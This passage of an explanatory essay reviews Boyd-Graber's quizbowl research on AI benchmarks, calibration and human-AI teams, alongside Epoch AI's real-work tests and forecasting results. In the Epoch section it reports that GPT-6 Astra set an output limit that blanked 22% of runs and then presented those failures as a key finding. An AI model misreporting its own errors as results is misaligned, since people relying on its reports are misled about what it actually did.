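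Multiple-choice questions also allow only one right answer when there may be several. One benchmark question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. The keyed answer is "accomplished", but the people who rated the options found "proud" more plausible. Balepur and his coauthors would rather have systems write a short answer without seeing any options, or choose an option and justify it. If a test keeps multiple choice, they suggest deducting points for wrong guesses, much as quizbowl does.

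*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. It used AI judges to look for questions that appear online, shortcuts that give the answer away, and violations of 19 writing rules that educators use. The judges found 47% of TruthfulQA questions online and at least two rule violations in every sampled HellaSwag question. These figures are rough, because the judges agreed only moderately with human annotators.

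The writing errors affected the rankings. When the researchers dropped every question with two or more errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first among ten models and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Dropping the same number of questions at random changed the order less. Dropping the questions with shortcuts, or the ones that appear online, didn't change it at all.

Repairing a benchmark can add new errors. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark, added wrong options written by language models. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The right answer is "zero", but one of the added options is "does not change", which means the same thing. The judges flagged 10% of questions in MMLU and 22% in MMLU-Pro for having more than one correct answer.

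The CMSC 470 final avoids some of these problems. The questions are new that day, so no model can have seen them in training. A writer loses points if a shortcut helps computers, and classmates will struggle with a badly ambiguous question. But the writers are students with one hour and no editor, so writing errors are likely. Guessing also distorts the scores. With four options, a computer guessing at random gets 25% right, which gives a difficulty of only 1.10 under the simple formula for a player of skill 0. A student can push the difficulty higher only by including a wrong option that computers choose often enough to score below 25%. The exam also tests only whether a computer can pick an answer. Multiple choice is easy to grade within a two-hour exam, but by the standard of the 2025 paper, a short written answer would be a better test.

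### Whether hard questions go out of date

Questions written to beat today's models may measure those models' quirks instead of a lasting weakness. Samuel Bowman and George Dahl raised an early version of this objection in 2021 in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They argued that building a test adversarially guarantees low scores for current models but obscures the abilities the test should measure.

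AdvScore provides evidence that test questions become dated. TrickMe had the highest score of the four question sets against 2020 models but had lost much of it by 2024. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA's score declined least, but its writers worked in 2023, after the older models in the comparison came out. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so its results can't show whether AdvQA is still hard for models of late 2026.

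Boyd-Graber and Börschinger anticipated this in 2020. They called the Goldilocks range a moving target and proposed a new test every year. Every system would answer at the same time, and developers could protest the rulings afterward. That deals with old questions, but not with Bowman and Dahl's point about abilities. If writers keep only the questions current models get wrong, each year's test will show where those models fail but not how much they can do. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger's advice to keep some easy questions helps, although students have no reason to write any under the scoring rule in the CMSC 470 final.

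### Short questions and long work

Another weakness of short questions is that they leave out long practical work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standard that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of that standard on average. They still counted this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

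In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the next versions. No model met the employee standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on the work tasks, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

This supports Boyd-Graber's distrust of leaderboards. Someone choosing between the two models by their overall index scores would have missed a large difference in how well they did Epoch's work. An overall score can also hide differences between kinds of benchmarks. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the same index but three points behind it on software engineering. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger had warned in 2020 against treating one number as a complete description of a system. Still, the 17-point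 gap comes from a small set of tasks at one organization, and in October two models with close index scores had tied on the work tasks.

The same results are also evidence that trivia isn't the remedy. Even a better-edited quizbowl question would not have revealed that GPT-6 Astra would mistake its own setup error for a discovery. Item response theory wouldn't have either, because it can only analyze answers to the questions on the test. Even benchmarks that imitate paid work have a milder form of this problem. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do the whole job.

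Boyd-Graber's rules for running a test hold up better than his preference for trivia questions. Epoch judged the models by the standard of people good at the job, had humans grade the results, and published examples of what went wrong, as he and Börschinger recommend. But a company that wants to know whether a model can do its work would learn more by giving it some of that work than by entering it in a trivia tournament.

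## Whether computers now beat people, and when to trust them

In 2018 Boyd-Graber told the public that computers were less clever than they looked. *What Is … a Research-Inspired Route to “Jeopardy!”?* (Levin, 2018) quotes him calling them "just good memorizers". Quizbowl questions that mention the composer Ignaz Pleyel often have Johannes Brahms as the answer, so QANTA learned to answer "Brahms" when it saw Pleyel's name. If a writer replaced the name with "a 19th-century pianist and composer", QANTA could no longer answer, because it had not learned who Pleyel was. On a podcast that year from the University of Maryland's Department of Computer Science, he explained that a program that sees "phosphonium ylide" can answer "Wittig reaction" without understanding any chemistry. He said most AI was "a collection of cheap tricks" done very fast.

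In May 2026 he told Carroll that computers now answer questions more accurately than people, including people who are good at it. On a recent set of quizbowl questions, the computer got 70% right and the humans about 55%. His criticism now is that computers are bad at judging when they are right, even though they know a great deal.

### The matches, and why Watson's win settled less than it seemed

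QANTA's early results were mixed. It tied four *Jeopardy!* champions 200–200 in Chicago in May 2015, and one of them said it was "like a very good eighth-grader", according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2015). That October it beat Ken Jennings 300–160, according to Maryland's institute for computer research, UMIACS (2015). It lost "badly" in 2016, then won 260–215 in Atlanta the next year, according to UMIACS. The University of Maryland's *Human-Computer Question Answering Competition at UMD* (2018) describes a tournament in which the best computer entry lost to a human team in the playoffs.

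In May 2019 four former *Jeopardy!* champions beat QANTA 190–160, a margin of only three toss-ups. Roger Craig, one of the four, told Carroll that they would probably have won about 60% of rematches. Carroll presents the match as one of the last that people could win, but according to QANTA's *Competitions* page, undergraduates fielded the 2019 entry and it was "not as high-powered" as the systems in the other matches. Accuracy over a whole question set is better evidence than any of these scores, although Carroll doesn't say which study the 70% and 55% come from.

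Boyd-Graber is also careful about the most famous match, Watson's 2011 win on *Jeopardy!*. On the podcast he said he would have given his left arm to work on it, but that IBM had set up the contest so that its system would do well. The show locks out any player who buzzes before certain lights come on. Watson got an electrical signal instead of watching for the lights, and it often beat people to the buzzer.

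Watson also benefited from having two human opponents, who were left "fighting over the scraps". If Watson had answered 25 of 60 clues and two equally good humans had split the other 35, Watson would have won easily, even though the humans answered more clues between them. These advantages wouldn't have helped Watson if it hadn't known the answers, so the match showed that a computer could answer hard questions, but not how much of the winning margin came from knowledge.

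### Being right and knowing it

In Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*, Boyd-Graber compares calibration to weather forecasting: it should rain on 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. Carroll gives an example closer to quizbowl, in which a question asks for the capital of Persia under the ruler who defeated the Median Empire. The humans and the AI both answer Persepolis, but the humans are 25% sure and the AI is 75% sure. Both are wrong, but the humans do better because their lower confidence is a better warning that the answer might be wrong.

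Squared error, also called the Brier score, is a simple way to measure this. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the error is the square of the difference between that number and the stated confidence. The error is 0.25², or about 0.06, for the humans' wrong answer and 0.75², or about 0.56, for the AI's. If Persepolis had been right, the two errors would have been swapped.

The score rewards honesty. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the player states a confidence *c*, the average cost is

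(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is zero only when the stated confidence equals the real chance, and the second depends on the player's knowledge. Carroll's accuracy figures show how confidence affects the score if we assume, unrealistically, that each side's stated confidence never varies. Humans who are right 55% of the time and state 55% confidence score 0.25. A computer that is right 70% of the time scores 0.21 if its stated confidence is 70%, but 0.29 if it is 98%. The more accurate player can therefore get the worse score, as the computer does here once its stated confidence exceeds about 89%.

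Someone who has to accept an answer without checking it should still pick the computer. Calibration matters when there is another option, such as looking the answer up or asking someone else. Yoo Yeon Sung, a former student of Boyd-Graber's who now works on AI for health care, told Carroll that a confident wrong answer is far worse than no answer. That depends on the stakes. A quizbowl guess breaks even at a one-in-three chance of being right, but if a wrong answer lost the player 90 points instead of 5, they would need to be 90% sure to break even.

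### What GRACE measured

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), with Boyd-Graber as senior author, is the main evidence for his claim about calibration. The researchers hired expert writers to produce 243 toss-up questions. Seventeen human teams then played in 93 matches, 55 of them against a language model (GPT-4, GPT-4o or the much smaller Mistral-7b). Each model could buzz only once its confidence passed a set threshold.

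The researchers scored six models with a measure called CalScore, where lower is better:

CalScore = 1 − *r*(average over the clues of (1 − *h*) × *g* × *c*)

Here *c* is the model's confidence at a given clue, and *g* is 1 if its guess is right and −1 if wrong. *h* is roughly the share of human teams that have already answered correctly, and *r* rescales the average to run from 0 to 1. A wrong guess at 75% confidence contributes −0.75 if no human team has answered correctly, but only −0.15 once 80% of them have. The idea is that an early mistake is more dangerous because people can't catch it.

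GPT-4 scored best at 0.59 and Mistral worst at 0.88, based on the confidence the models stated in words. However, CalScore can reward overconfidence, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. If a guess has a 70% chance of being right, its average contribution before the human adjustment is 0.4 times the stated confidence, so a model does best by claiming 100%. Squared error would penalize that exaggeration.

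The researchers also report squared error, and the results are similar. The best of the six models, GPT-4o, scored 0.27. A program that always answered "50%" would have scored 0.25 and beaten all of them.

Sung and colleagues asked fifteen human players to guess after each clue and say whether they would buzz. On most questions, the humans were more than 50% likely to buzz when their guess was right, while the models were less than 45% likely to. The models were also usually more likely than the humans to buzz when wrong. Some of the models' mistakes were bizarre, such as answering a question about the treatise *Philosophical Investigations* with "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe".

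The study probably exaggerates the gap. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses and confidence while writing, and the researchers encouraged clues that led it to give wrong answers with high confidence. They also set the buzzing thresholds using older, easier questions, which would make the models buzz too readily on hard ones. GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than the humans in every subject. GRACE is good evidence that the strongest players judged their own knowledge better than 2024 models did on questions meant to fool computers, but it doesn't show that people in general are better calibrated.

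### Mixed teams

Boyd-Graber's group now studies people and computers playing on the same side. In *What can AI do for me* (2018), the researchers had already given quizbowl players a computer teammate and put the human in charge. The largest test so far is *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), again with Boyd-Graber as senior author. Twenty-three experienced players in nine teams played 24 games in June 2025 with a pool of 16 AI agents, which they knew only by nicknames.

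Before each game, a team picked two agents. The agents could buzz on toss-ups by themselves, but the humans could mute one for the rest of the game. One agent buzzed on "a large-headed man with a multicolored top hat" and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team muted it immediately. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on.

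On bonus questions, the humans first agreed on an answer without the agents' help. They then saw each agent's answer, confidence and explanation, and made the final decision. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The humans correctly answered nitrogen, and they kept that answer after seeing that one agent had answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other nitrogen with 87%.

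The humans' first answer was right 42.6% of the time, and an agent picked at random was right 59.2% of the time. The team's final answer was right 81.4% of the time. A team that always knew which agent to copy would have been right 77.5% of the time, so the humans were adding something of their own.

People rarely dropped a right answer for an agent's wrong one. They did so in 1.5% of the cases where they could have, or roughly ten answers in the whole study. They missed a right answer from an agent in 3.7% of the cases where their own was wrong. Gor and colleagues don't say how many of those right answers came with a poor explanation, but they report that people gave up wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues from the question.

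The humans made their worst errors when one agent agreed with their wrong answer and the other agent was right. In those cases, they missed the right answer 60.7% of the time. An earlier version of *AI, Take the Wheel* reported 64.5%, based on only 31 cases, so the exact figure is uncertain.

When these players misjudged the AI, they more often trusted themselves too much. Maryland Today reports that the researchers had expected the opposite. The results also don't quite fit the public summary. Carroll writes that the paper found that people believe in themselves less than they should, and Boyd-Graber calls giving up a right answer the worst case, though it was the rarer mistake. The results better support his other complaint, that "AI is banking on trust that it hasn't earned". When players chose between answers by looking at the agents' confidence, they were right only 52.3% of the time.

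### The remedies he proposes

Gor and colleagues draw five recommendations from the games:

- Let people turn the AI on or off by topic and difficulty.
- Put different systems' confidence on a common scale, so that 90% from one means the same as 90% from another.
- Show people where the AI has been right and wrong during their work together.
- Point out when the AI is confident on a subject where the user tends to struggle.
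- Make explanations cite specific evidence from the question.

The last one has the most interesting evidence. The researchers compared the features of an explanation that predicted a right answer with those that made people choose it. Explanations that showed an understanding of the question tended to come with right answers, but people were drawn to quotation marks and to wording that resembled the question. Citing evidence was the only feature that ranked near the top both for predicting right answers and for attracting people. In one game, a team dropped its own answer, which an agent had backed with 95% confidence, and switched to the right answer, which another agent had backed with 80%, because it trusted that agent's citation more.

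None of the five has been tested as a remedy yet. The study observed players without experimentally varying the explanations or confidence scores. If developers add citations to every answer because people like them, citations could become a less reliable sign of accuracy.

The group has built some of these ideas into its contest. The leaderboard at QANTA (2026) scores AI agents on calibration and on how much they improve a simulated teammate, a small language model. But it measures calibration by the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, not the squared difference. An agent that is right 70% of the time has an average difference of 0.42 if it always reports 70% confidence, but only 0.30 if it always reports 100%. The rule therefore rewards the overconfidence that Boyd-Graber complains about, and switching to squared error would fix it.

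### Are newer models better calibrated?

The models in these two studies date from 2023 to 2025, so his claim needs checking against newer ones. The best 2026 models are often better calibrated, but not on every task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models available in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two leading models in July, the gap was only 0.1 points.

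The same model did much worse on a question-answering test. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol gave its confidence as 90% or more, that confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of those answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. A model's calibration on one kind of work therefore may not carry over to another.

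*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and also found that newer models aren't always better calibrated. Two models beat the human tester's squared-error score, but one tester's score is weak evidence of how models compare with people.

A model can also be overconfident and still rank its answers usefully by how likely they are to be right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it predicted it could settle, state its odds for each, and then try 87 of them. When a problem it settled was compared with one it didn't, the settled problem had the better odds about 71% of the time. This ranking can help a mathematician decide which problem to give the model, even if the odds are too high. The results also make the description "good memorizers" look out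 of date, since an open conjecture has no published answer to memorize.

Forecasting is a broader test, because forecasters have to state probabilities and are penalized heavily when they are confident and wrong. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Humans still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the professionals.

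There is other evidence of a tie, but it is disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with unusually accurate human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to Wilson's results, because humans and bots competed in the same season.

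Forecasting scores also reward knowledge and research, so a tie doesn't prove that the bots are as well calibrated as the professionals. But the tie makes it hard to argue that AI in general can't judge its own uncertainty. The top AI forecasters are usually specialized systems from startups, though, and Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. Boyd-Graber's claim was right about the models he tested. The best current systems are poorly calibrated on some tasks, but they are no longer worse calibrated than people in general.

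### From quizbowl to medicine and office work

Boyd-Graber says the research matters outside "silly trivia games" and gives medicine as an example of a field where poorly communicated uncertainty can do harm. But Gor and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to medical diagnosis or legal review, where people make decisions under different pressures.

There are good reasons for that caution. A quizbowl team finds out within seconds whether an answer was right, so it can quickly learn which agent to trust. Over the rounds, the players got much better at picking the right agent when the agents disagreed. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or may never find out. The players also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which probably protected them from copying it, but many people at work ask the AI first.

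Gor and colleagues cite research in which judges ignored useful AI advice about bail, and other research in which doctors reading medical images changed correct diagnoses to match the AI's. The low rate of over-reliance among trivia experts is therefore a poor guide to how often doctors will defer to a computer.

Office work is even less like a bonus question. An AI agent that spends hours on a report makes many small decisions, and the reader can't tell from a single confidence score at the end which ones to check. Hal Daumé gave Carroll a simple example, an AI travel agent that might add an extra zero to a payment. The recommendations to show evidence and a track record seem useful here too, but someone would have to test them on this kind of work.

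People may also contribute less as AI improves. Carroll points out that teams of humans and computers were the best chess players for years, until computers alone could beat them in the 2010s. The mixed quizbowl teams beat their agents in 2025, but those agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeating the comparison with current models would show whether the humans still help.

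### What he says about larger risks

Boyd-Graber says little in these interviews about the larger dangers of AI. He told Carroll that he wants people "to be able to live happily and productively alongside AI", and joked about avoiding "enslavement by robots". He told Maryland Today that he doesn't simply want to replace humans with computers. Carroll adds that Boyd-Graber is looking for ways to ensure humans keep the final say over answers. He also teaches alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, in his natural language processing course.

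He doesn't say in either interview how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, or whether developers should slow down. The joke and his teaching on alignment don't show whether he dismisses the risk or expects a disaster.
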